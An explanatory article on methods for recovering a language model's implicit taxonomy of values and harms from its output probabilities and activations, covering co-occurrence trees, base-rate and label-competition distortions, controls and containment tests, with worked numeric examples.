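# Recovering a language model's taxonomy of values and harms from its outputs

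## What it means for a model to have a taxonomy of values and harms

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and during training it comes to group related words and ideas, such as "cruelty" with "bullying" and "loyalty" with "duty". Nobody writes this grouping down, so researchers have to infer it from the model's outputs or from the numbers it computes to produce them. A model's implicit taxonomy is the grouping and ranking of concepts that its behaviour or internals imply, whether or not the model can generate a description of it. Developers use their own lists of values (honesty, kindness) and harms (violence, harassment) to train and test models, but the model's grouping may not match those lists.

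One person might classify fraud as theft because the victim loses money, another as lying because the method is deceit, and a third might give it its own category. MLCommons, an industry association that tests AI systems, maintains a widely known list of harm categories called AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) classifies fraud as a financial crime and theft as a property crime, puts both under "nonviolent crimes", and has no category for lying.

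Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse help with theft and never mentions fraud. If the model groups fraud with theft, the refusals may spread to requests for fake invoices. If it groups fraud with lying, honesty training might lead it to refuse those requests instead, but perhaps also to refuse harmless ones, such as help planning a surprise party. If it does neither, fraud needs its own training examples. These predictions could fail, but a developer can't make them from the official list alone.

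### The numbers researchers work with

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are its output distribution. After "Selling a forged painting as an original is a form of", a model might assign 0.5 to "fraud", 0.2 to "deception" and 0.05 to "theft" (the numbers are invented). To generate text, the program running the model picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

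The model computes those probabilities by passing each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. Given a few hundred sentences about spite and a few hundred about kindness, the probe finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups, and the weights give a direction for the concept.

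An embedding is also a list of numbers, but it represents a whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If "fraud" were (3, 4), "theft" (4, 3) and "lying" (0, 5), each length would be 5, so fraud and theft would score 24/25 = 0.96, and fraud and lying 20/25 = 0.80. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more.

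Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, say a thousand conversations in which an assistant refuses to write scam emails.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Suppose people rank four values in the order benevolence, self-direction, security, power, and a model swaps the middle two. Spearman's formula is $\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. Here it gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The coefficient ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

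### Stated, output and activation taxonomies

A model's stated taxonomy is the one it gives when asked where concepts such as fraud belong. Its output taxonomy comes from the probabilities it assigns across many texts, for instance from whether "crime" is likely wherever "fraud" is. Its activation taxonomy comes from distances and directions among its internal activations. These three taxonomies can differ within the same model.

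Economists have long distinguished the preferences people report from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in answer to general questions with its decisions in concrete scenarios. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) measured the gap between stated and revealed preferences. They asked models to choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a logistic regression to 400 problems, weighting each difference between the options to predict the choice, and tested it on 100 new ones. It predicted the choice 80.4% of the time, but the attribute that contributed most to its prediction matched the one the language model named only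 61.0% of the time.

Naming an attribute at random would score 25%, and when Freedman and Toni swapped in an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in only 0.3% of answers. The stated reasons therefore carry information, but they are still a poor substitute for observing the models' choices, though the regression is also a reconstruction and may sometimes identify the wrong attribute as the driver.

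Grammar allows a sharper comparison, because a model's probabilities directly measure what it has learned. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded which sentence each of 21 open models made more probable. They also asked the models directly which sentence was grammatical. Both methods gave mostly correct answers, but agreement between them was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model had some private access to itself, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's, but they did not.

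The figure of 0.25 comes from tests of grammar on models from early 2025 or before, so it should not be assumed to hold for ethics or for newer models. But anyone who treats a model's answer about its categories as a measure of its probabilities still has to show that the two agree. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests, more mildly, that prompting and measuring probabilities may test different abilities, in which case a full account needs both.

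Stated answers can also change when a question is repeated. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put each question to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times at a low temperature. More than half of the questions in a subjective task, predicting emojis, received inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematical problems stayed consistent. Recovering a taxonomy from stated answers therefore requires asking each question many times. Output probabilities avoid this particular problem because one reading gives the whole distribution from which the repeated answers are drawn.

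A model's outputs can also differ from its activations. The best evidence comes from Wu and Shi (2026), *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They gave the open model Gemma 4 12B a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The model was asked to rate, from 1 to 6, how far various motives explained what the physician did next. At the point where the digit would appear, Wu and Shi averaged the digits, weighted by their probabilities, and also applied a linear probe for the same motive to the activations. They put both readings on one scale, where 1 stands for texts that state the motive and 0 for texts that state its opposite.

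When the physician reported the fraud inside the clinic, the probe and the rating gave similar values for intent to harm the colleague, 0.10 and −0.02. For duty, the probe gave 0.69 and the rating 1.18. For concern for others, the probe gave 0.05 and the rating 0.79, so the model's output attributed a motive to the physician that the probe barely detected in its activations. A probe detects only what lies along its own direction, so it may have missed some concern represented elsewhere in the activations. The duty probe, at least, does respond to duty, since its reading rose to between 0.84 and 0.92 when the story stated that motive outright. These results cover one character's motives in one model, so they show that a gap between probe and rating can exist but not how common it is.

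Even examining a model's activations does not identify a single taxonomy. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 open models short phrases about conduct that was wrong, imprudent, rude, ugly or badly reasoned. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", the standard to which the models gave the highest probability matched the human annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time. Yet the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that affected moral verdicts affected verdicts under the other standards about as much. Their share of the effect on moral phrases, divided by their share on the other phrases, was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

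A researcher would conclude from those heads alone that the models lump theft together with bad manners, but would conclude from the category answers that they distinguish the two. The models contain information about categories but make little use of it in their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the direction that carries this information in eight models, the preference for the better version of a moral phrase fell by 2 to 11% in seven of them.

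### The human yardsticks

To judge any taxonomy recovered from a model, a researcher needs a human taxonomy to compare it with. Psychologists have developed several, and the industry's lists of harms could also be used.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours, such as self-direction and stimulation, are compatible and opposites, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values and tested the division on 6,059 people in 10 countries. The order of values around the circle matters more than the borders between them. Schwartz called the original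 division arbitrary and compared the circle to the continuum of colours, and researchers may merge neighbours to work with 19, ten, four or two values.

Moral Foundations Theory starts from moral judgments instead of life goals. Its original version has five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Care and fairness are called "individualizing" because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and the other three are called "binding" because they hold groups together. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reported that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the rest, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality, making six concerns in total, partly because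 answers to the older questionnaire had fitted the five-part model poorly.

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, reject separate moral mechanisms. They argue that people condemn an act to the degree that they intuitively perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Norm violations and negative feeling also play a part, so they say morality is about harm, but not "just" harm. They treat the "foundations" as labels for varieties of value, much as genres are labels for varieties of music. A harm theorist who wanted a taxonomy might classify victims instead. Jake Womick and colleagues, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), group the targets of harm into the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine.

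In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) approach this dispute by examining whether the foundations have separate directions in a model's activations or collapse onto a single axis of harm. Finding separate directions would not by itself settle the dispute, because Schein and Gray accept that the foundations name real varieties of value. A model could distinguish these varieties while a single perception of harm still drove its judgments.

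Harm lists have a more practical origin. AILuminate was designed to grade chatbots, with 1,000 test prompts per category in each of two sets. Its 12 categories fall into three groups: physical hazards such as violent crimes, nonphysical ones such as privacy and hate, and contextual ones (sexual content and specialised advice) that matter only in some applications. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version that aimed for mutually exclusive categories. In version 1.0, each prompt belongs to one category but a response may violate several, and human raters need only decide whether it violates any. The list covers some falsehoods, such as defamation, which it defines as false and damaging statements about living people. It generally doesn't cover lies that damage nobody's reputation and serve no crime.

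| Yardstick | Shape | Where fraud goes | What a matching model would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz value circle | Circle | Nowhere directly, since the circle sorts goals and not acts | Neighbouring values rise and fall together, opposite ones conflict |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Several dimensions in two clusters | Mainly fairness, whose opposite is cheating | Care lies nearer to fairness than to authority |
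| Dyadic morality | One dimension | Wherever the perceived harm puts it | Condemnation tracks perceived harm across all kinds of act |
| AILuminate | A nearly flat list | Nonviolent crimes | Fraud groups with theft and hacking |

Human taxonomies differ in shape, so "the model matches human taxonomies" has no single meaning. The recovery method also affects the shape of the result. A procedure that builds trees, like the one researchers have used on emotion words, cannot return a circle. Clustering, which others have applied to values observed in real conversations, returns groups even where the values have no clear boundaries between them.

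A model's answers can also fit a theory on one test and not on another. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a standard 57-item questionnaire on the Schwartz values, 300 times for each of several prompts. Under most prompts, the models ranked the values much as humans do, with rank correlations above 0.8 in many cases. They reproduced the theory's circular arrangement of the values much less reliably. For Gemini 1.0 Pro at temperature zero, the misfit between the model's map of the values and the human one was 0.11 when the prompt assigned the model one value to hold, and 0.71 when it gave only a person's title and surname.

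## Building a tree from asymmetric co-occurrence

*Deriving concept hierarchies from text* (Sanderson and Croft, 1999) describes the simplest way to turn text into a tree of concepts. Sanderson and Croft wanted to give people searching a document collection a menu that ran from general topics to specific ones. To order the topics, they used an asymmetry in how words occur together. Suppose 50 articles mention smog, 300 mention pollution, and 45 mention both. Then 90% of the smog articles mention pollution, but only 15% of the pollution articles mention smog, so pollution is probably the broader topic.

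Their rule makes term $x$ the parent of term $y$ if

$$P(x \mid y) \ge 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad P(y \mid x) < 1,$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ is the share of the documents containing $y$ that also contain $x$. For pollution and smog the two shares are 0.9 and 0.15. Sanderson and Croft first required $P(x \mid y) = 1$, but a few stray documents were enough to disqualify many pairs, so they settled on 0.8 after an informal look at the results. Anoop, Asharaf and Deepak (2016), in *Learning Concept Hierarchies through Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, went back to the strict version for concepts extracted from news articles. A term can have several parents, so the result is strictly a directed acyclic graph (a set of arrows that never lead back to where they started), but "tree" is a convenient shorthand.

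Eight people then judged pairs of terms from 50 of these hierarchies, along with randomly matched pairs from the same documents. They found 67% of the rule's pairs interesting and 51% of the random ones. Among the interesting pairs, they judged the lower term to be a type of the upper one in 23% of the rule's pairs and 8% of the random ones, and an aspect of it in 49% and 47%. The random pairs also had the more frequent term on top, so frequency alone produced "aspect" links at almost the same rate as the full rule.

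The rule can also place a concept under something it is related to but not a kind of. *A Web-scale system for scientific knowledge exploration* (Shen, Ma and Wang, 2018) used a weighted version of the rule to arrange more than 200,000 scientific concepts. Human judges accepted 78% of a sample of 500 links. Many of the bad links resembled the one that put polycystic kidney disease under "kidney". Most papers on the disease mention the organ, but a disease isn't a kind of organ. In a tree of harms built this way, ransomware might end up under "computers".

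### From documents to output probabilities

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to a model's output distribution. Their procedure needs no document collection and no human labels:

1. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 sentences expressing emotions that were as diverse as possible.
2. The researchers added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each sentence and gave it to the model under study.
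3. They recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words as the next word, using a word list from a 1987 psychology study by Phillip Shaver and colleagues, and kept the 100 likeliest words for each sentence. This gives a matrix $Y$ with a row for each sentence and a column for each word.
4. They computed the matching matrix $C = Y^T Y$. Its entry for words $a$ and $b$ is $C_{ab} = \sum_n Y_{na} Y_{nb}$: multiply the two words' probabilities on each sentence and add up the products. The entry is large when the model gives both words high probability on the same sentences.
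5. They made $a$ a child of $b$ if

$$\frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} > t \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ib}} < \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}}.$$

The first ratio estimates $P(b \mid a)$, so the threshold $t$ corresponds to Sanderson and Croft's 0.8. The second condition requires $P(b \mid a)$ to be greater than $P(a \mid b)$. If "joy" is likely wherever "optimism" is, but "optimism" is less often likely where "joy" is, then "optimism" becomes a child of "joy".

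If the probabilities in each row add up to 1, we can pick a sentence at random and draw two words independently from its distribution. The first ratio is then exactly the chance that the second word is $b$ given that the first was $a$.

### How well the emotion trees matched human ones

Okawa and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-2 and on three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. Larger Llama models produced larger and deeper trees at every threshold the researchers tried.

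They then compared the trees with Shaver's emotion wheel, which groups the words into love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. They correlated the distance between two words on the wheel with their distance in the tree, which they measured in two ways. In the first, they cut each tree into clusters and counted two words as 0 apart if they shared a cluster and 1 apart if they didn't. In the second, they counted the links between the two words in the tree.

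| Model | Correlation with the wheel, by cluster | Correlation with the wheel, by path |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.51 | 0.55 |

These correlations are respectable for a method that doesn't use the wheel, but they give weaker support to the claim that larger models agree better with human psychology. The 70B model scored highest on both measures, and the largest model did no better than the smallest on the path measure. The trees became more elaborate with each increase in model size, but they moved closer to the wheel only between 8B and 70B.

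Since GPT-4o wrote the sentences, the trees might reflect how GPT-4o represents emotions rather than how Llama does. Okawa and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Again, related emotions clustered together and the 70B tree was deeper than the 8B one. The same clustering appeared when they replaced "emotion" with "sentiment" in the added phrase, and when they used versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step. For a test on wine, GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each of 126 aroma words, and the tree from Llama 405B grouped the aromas much as a standard tasting chart does. The evidence from these checks is mostly visual, so it shows that the method produces sensible groups in several settings but not how accurate each link is.

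Larger trees also tended to go with higher accuracy. Okawa and colleagues had Llama 405B answer as 26 personas, using phrases such as "As a Buddhist" or "As a 70-year-old person". They built a tree for each persona from the 5,000 sentences and tested the persona's accuracy on 2,700 other scenarios, each written to evoke a particular emotion. Total path length, the sum of the depths of all the words in the tree, correlated with accuracy at $r = 0.84$, compared with $r = 0.48$ for average depth.

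The 0.84 correlation is the best sign so far that a recovered tree is related to the model's behaviour, but it may come mostly from how varied a persona's answers are. When Llama answered as a physically disabled person, for example, it mislabelled 26.5% of all emotions as "frustration". Overusing one word like this lowers accuracy. It also tends to make the tree shallow, because a word that is likely on almost every sentence becomes the direct parent of many others.

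One model can also produce different trees for different personas. Of around 100 links in each tree, 12 differed between the trees for a man and a woman, and 69 between those for a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old. Anyone who uses this method to report a model's taxonomy of harms should therefore say which persona the prompt gave the model.

### A worked example with harms

Take three labels, harm, fraud and theft, and three short texts. After each text comes the phrase "This is a case of", and a model gives these invented probabilities:

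| Text | Harm | Fraud | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake charity collects donations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A cashier empties the till | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A driver hits a cyclist | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The matching-matrix entry for harm and fraud is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.295. The entry for fraud with itself is 0.1725, and the entry for fraud and theft is 0.0825. Fraud's row therefore adds up to 0.55, which equals its total in the table because each text's probabilities add up to 1. Harm's row adds up to 1.9.

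So P(harm given fraud) is 0.295/0.55 = 0.54, and P(fraud given harm) is 0.295/1.9 = 0.16. Only the first exceeds 0.3, the threshold Okawa and colleagues used for their persona trees, so fraud becomes a child of harm. The same calculation makes theft a child of harm. P(theft given fraud) and P(fraud given theft) are both only 0.15, so fraud and theft are not linked, and the tree matches the one most people would draw.

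The link between fraud and harm is weaker than it looks. Harm has an average probability of 1.9/3 = 0.63 over the three texts but only 0.54 given fraud, so fraud makes harm slightly less likely. The link passes the threshold because harm is likely on every text, including the traffic accident.

### Why the direction depends on base rates

A label's base rate is its overall probability, regardless of which other labels it occurs with. This method uses only the base rates to determine which of two linked labels is the parent.

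The reason is that $C$ is symmetric: the entry for harm and fraud is the same number as the entry for fraud and harm. Both sides of the second condition have $C_{ab}$ on top, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$\sum_i C_{ib} > \sum_i C_{ai}.$$

When each text's probabilities add up to 1, these sums are the two labels' total probabilities, so the label with the larger total is the parent. Co-occurrence then determines whether a link exists but doesn't affect its direction.

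Now suppose we replace the fake charity with five copies of a blatant scam, on which the model gives harm 0.3, fraud 0.6 and theft 0.1. Harm's total becomes 2.9 and fraud's 3.15, and their shared entry in $C$ becomes 0.995. P(harm given fraud) is now 0.32 and P(fraud given harm) is 0.34. Both exceed the threshold and the second is larger, so harm becomes a child of fraud. This can happen without any change in the model, because the new collection consists mostly of texts on which it scores fraud higher than harm.

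In *More than just Frequency?* (2021), Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde tested four measures for identifying which of two related nouns is broader, as with fish and cod. Two of them measure how far the contexts of one word include the contexts of the other, which is close to Sanderson and Croft's idea. On more than 100,000 pairs from WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations, those two were right 72.2% and 73.0% of the time, while picking the more frequent word was right 73.2% of the time.

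Bott and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how much more frequent the broader word was and split the list into ten equal groups. Frequency and the measures that tracked it were almost perfect in the first seven groups, but mostly wrong in the last two, where the narrower word was more frequent. The fourth measure, which is based on how informative a word's typical contexts are, scored only 65.1% overall but got some of those pairs right.

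Frequency is a useful clue because broad words are usually more common, but the exceptions matter for harms. Homicide is a broader category than murder, but "homicide" is a technical term and "murder" is an everyday word. A tree that ranks labels by total probability could easily put murder above homicide.

### What else distorts the probabilities

**Labels compete for probability.** A fake charity is both a fraud and a harm, so someone asked about each label separately might be nearly certain that both apply. Next-token probabilities can't both be near 1, because they sum to 1. A model that gives the specific word a high probability has little left for the general one. Suppose it gives fraud 0.97 and harm 0.02 on the charity, theft 0.97 and harm 0.02 on the till, and harm 0.98 on the accident, with 0.01 for each remaining label. P(harm given fraud) drops to 0.03 and the method no longer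 recovers the tree, even though the model might say yes if asked whether fraud is harmful.

Synonyms make the competition worse. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that a correct answer can lose because other wordings of it take some of the probability. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the other option was written "U.S. of A." In a harm tree, "scam", "swindle" and "con" take probability from "fraud". When a concept has many names, each name will have a lower total, and the method will treat each as narrower than it should.

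**Multiplying probabilities assumes independence.** Okawa and colleagues interpret $C_{ab}$ as proportional to the probability that both words describe a sentence. They state one assumption, that the probability of a word coming next equals the probability that it describes the sentence. Multiplying the probabilities also requires that, once the sentence is known, whether one word fits doesn't depend on whether the other does. This is false for a parent and its child. If the chance that the fake charity counts as fraud is 0.4, and all fraud is harm, then the chance that both labels apply is also 0.4. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of harm instead gives 0.2. The same formula gives P(fraud given fraud) as 0.1725/0.55 = 0.31, when it should be 1. The ratio is exact for drawing two words, but it should not be read as the probability that a fraud is a harm.

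**Many labels have several tokens.** A single next-token reading contains a label's full probability only if the label is one token long. The first token of "financial crime" is probably "financial", which could also begin "financial loss". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) examines ways to combine the probabilities of all the tokens. Multiplying them penalises long labels, because each extra factor is below 1. Taking the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product for a label of $n$ tokens) removes that penalty but favours phrases that are easy to complete, such as "Business & Finance", where "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". The paper corrects for this by dividing the geometric mean by the same label's score on empty inputs such as "N/A". Averaged over eight classification tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1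 score, which accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, from 54.2 to 63.5 out of 100.

**Post-training concentrates the distribution.** Post-training turns a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how many next tokens a model effectively chooses between. Assistants had two to five times fewer plausible options than their base models, and at the start of an answer the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. The method relies on the probabilities of options other than the most likely one, but with 1.2 effective options, most of each row in $Y$ is close to zero.

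Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a model can describe a distribution correctly even when its answers are concentrated on one option. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it in one call to write out the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. They also measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions in OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the distance rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. Sampling on request is a different task from naming a harm, and the DeepSeek-R1 trees show that a post-trained model can still yield a hierarchy. But an assistant may produce a flat tree because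 its probabilities are concentrated, not because it lacks a taxonomy.

**Refusals reduce the weight of the texts that matter most.** After a graphic description of abuse, an assistant may put most of its probability on the opening of a refusal. If a refusal took 90% of the probability after the fake charity text, that text's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 would shrink to 0.05 and 0.04. Their product would fall from 0.2 to 0.002, a hundredth of its original value. Rescaling each row to add up to 1 restores the text's weight, assuming the remaining 10% is divided in the same proportions as the whole would have been without the refusal.

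Probabilities can also differ from what a model goes on to write. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites several studies in which first-token probabilities differed substantially from generated answers, or changed with the labels and order of the options. To reduce the effect of labels and order, the paper averages over several prompt templates and reverses the order of the options. It also describes earlier work by others that estimated each action's probability by sampling responses repeatedly. Both methods would suit a harm tree, though repeated sampling takes much more computation than reading one distribution per text.

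### Controls that would make a harm tree credible

The simplest control is to use a balanced set of texts, with equal numbers for each narrow label. The wine test did this with ten sentences per aroma. In the example above, keeping one copy of the blatant scam instead of five gives P(harm given fraud) = 0.37 and P(fraud given harm) = 0.16, which puts fraud back under harm. With balanced texts, a label's total measures how many kinds of case it covers, which is much closer to what "broader" means. A researcher should still vary the mix of texts and keep only the links that point the same way each time.

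Requiring a clear margin helps too. Shen and colleagues drew a link only if one conditional share exceeded the other by a set amount, usually between 0.2 and 0.5. The reversed link in the scam-heavy collection would have failed this test because its margin was 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the original link.

A base-rate correction adjusts for words that a model favours regardless of the text. Holtzman and colleagues divide each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt. Suppose "This is a case of", with no text before it, gives harm a probability of 0.6 and fraud and theft 0.2 each. Dividing the original table by these numbers and rescaling each row to add up to 1 lowers P(harm given fraud) from 0.54 to 0.32 and raises P(fraud given harm) from 0.16 to 0.23, so fraud only narrowly remains a child of harm.

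The correction can only be partial, because if a researcher rescaled the table until every label had the same total, every pair would tie and no link would have a direction. The totals are the only information about direction in the matching matrix, so a corrected tree still needs other evidence about which concept is broader, such as a containment test.

Shuffling a label's numbers tests whether its link to another label is real. In the example, the fraud column's three numbers can be put in six orders, and the average entry for fraud with harm over all six is 1.9 × 0.55/3 = 0.348. The real entry was lower, at 0.295, so the example gives no sign that the model associates fraud with harm. With thousands of texts, a researcher could shuffle a thousand times and keep only the links that beat 95% of the shuffles. Competition between labels makes this test strict. When the rows add up to 1, a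 label's matches with other labels must fall below chance on average, because it always matches itself better than chance. The test can't detect whether a link's direction is reversed, because shuffling leaves every total unchanged.

The best way to keep labels from competing is to ask about each one separately. *MoVa* (2025) does this for moral foundations and human values. The model answers 1 or 0 for each dimension, and the score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. In one example, the probabilities of 1 and 0 for sanctity are 0.697 and 0.301, which gives sanctity a score of 0.70 without lowering the score for fairness. This approach requires access to the probabilities. DeepSeek's interface returned the same placeholder value for every candidate token, which reduced each score to 0 or 1.

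Suppose the model gave the following answers to separate questions. This version adds a harmless text because, if every text were harmful, no method could show that fraud implies harm.

| Text | Harm | Fraud | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake charity collects donations | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A cashier empties the till | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A driver hits a cyclist | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A neighbour waters the plants | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

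The rows no longer add up to 1, so we should divide by fraud's total, 1.06, rather than by the sum of its row in $C$. This makes P(harm given fraud) 0.94, well above harm's average of 0.71, and P(fraud given harm) 0.35. This is much better evidence for the link than the first table. The calculation still multiplies probabilities as though the labels were independent, and the link's direction still comes from the totals, but the totals now reflect how many texts each label fits.

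### Grouping labels without naming a parent

Another way to avoid the direction problem is to use unnamed groups as the tree's branching points, so that no label has to be broader than another. *From Logits to Hierarchies* (Palumbo, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2024) builds such a tree from a classifier that sorts items into a flat list of classes. The algorithm picks the group of classes with the lowest total confidence, hides it, and checks where the classifier's probability for that group's items goes instead. If the classifier rates pictures of dogs as most likely to be cats once the dog class is hidden, the algorithm merges dogs with cats. It repeats this until one group is left.

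The method takes under a minute on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 0.80 on a measure of how cleanly the branches separate the true classes, where 1 is perfect. A neural network designed to learn hierarchies scored 0.10. The method mistakenly grouped whales with fish, and dogsleds and snowmobiles with huskies, presumably because their images share snowy backgrounds.

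Palumbo and colleagues tested this method only on images, although Okawa and colleagues describe it as using the outputs of language models. It would extend fairly naturally to harms. A researcher could take texts that a model labels as fraud, remove "fraud" from the list of options, and see whether the probability moves to "theft" or to "lying". This is close to what a developer wants to know when deciding which refusals might spread. The algorithm needs each label to rank first on some texts. In the first table of the worked example, "harm" ranks first on all three texts, so "fraud" would have no texts to reassign. The algorithm would work better with labels of roughly equal breadth.

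### Whether anyone has tried this on values or harms

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a tree of values or harms built from a matching matrix. The output-based evidence for the method comes from emotions and wine, where people had already drawn wheels with broad categories at the centre and narrow ones at the rim. Harm lists tend to be flatter, and the Schwartz values form a circle, which a tree cannot represent.

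Llama Guard is a model that Meta trained to read a text and output "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes such as S1 and S3 for the harm categories involved. It can list several codes at once, so a high probability for one category lowers the others less than it would with next-word labels. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares ways of turning these outputs into a score for each category. Adding up the probabilities of all likely outputs that contain a code worked better than reading the code's probability at the point where it appeared. On about 2,300 synthetic texts, each breaking two or three rules, it raised Llama Guard 3's area under the ROC curve (the chance that a text which violates a category scores higher than one which doesn't) from 0.78 to 0.91. A table of these scores could serve directly as $Y$, but the result would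 show only how the model relates categories that Meta chose.

The nearest published work on moral structure infers priorities instead of a tree. *CORDA* (2026) gave ten models moral scenarios and compared their choices of action with several fixed orderings of moral principles. Nine models' choices best fitted an ordering that puts avoiding direct personal harm ahead of minimising total harm. The researchers call this a behavioural profile and don't claim to have found an internal hierarchy. When told which ordering to follow, all ten models moved towards it on average, but this largely failed when the ordering required harmful-looking outputs. The researchers suggest that safety training taught the models to avoid such outputs regardless of the stated priorities. If so, a harm tree built from an assistant's probabilities could partly reflect which words its training discouraged, and building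 a second tree from the base model would be a sensible check.

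## Testing whether one concept contains another

A containment test checks whether a model treats everything that falls under one concept as also falling under another. If it treats all blackmail as coercion, but not all coercion as blackmail, coercion is the broader concept. Co-occurrence trees take the direction of a link from each label's total probability, so they need separate evidence of containment. Researchers can ask the model about the two concepts, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the same text with each concept in place.

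### Asking the model

The oldest way to test whether a language model places one concept inside another is to have it fill in a blank. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. In 2020 Allyson Ettinger gave BERT, a model trained to predict missing words, sentences such as "a robin is a ___". BERT's first guess was right about 40% of the time and its top five guesses always included a right answer, but Ettinger tested only 18 words. A second team tested 576 words, and BERT scored 68% with singular nouns and 44% with plural ones. Making a noun plural doesn't change which category it belongs to, so the method was partly measuring BERT's sensitivity to grammar.

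Newer studies usually ask a yes-or-no question as well. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared the two forms on the same pairs of words. For "poodle" and "mammal", the scores are

$$l_{\text{blank}} = \log\frac{P(\text{mammal})}{1-P(\text{mammal})} \quad \text{and} \quad l_{\text{yes/no}} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

One test of whether one concept contains another scores the model's next word after "A poodle is a kind of", and another scores its answer to "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" In the small model Gemma 2 2B, the two scores correlated at 0.76 across all pairs of concepts. The correlation was only 0.55 among the true pairs and 0.45 among the false ones, so much of the overall agreement came from both scores separating true pairs from false ones. After "Olives are a kind of", the model's most likely next word was "fruit", yet it answered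 no when asked whether olives are fruit.

The yes-or-no form works better for testing containment. A true pair outscored a false one 97% of the time, even in this small model. The fill-in-the-blank form has the same competition problem as co-occurrence trees, because "dog" takes probability from "mammal" although both are correct.

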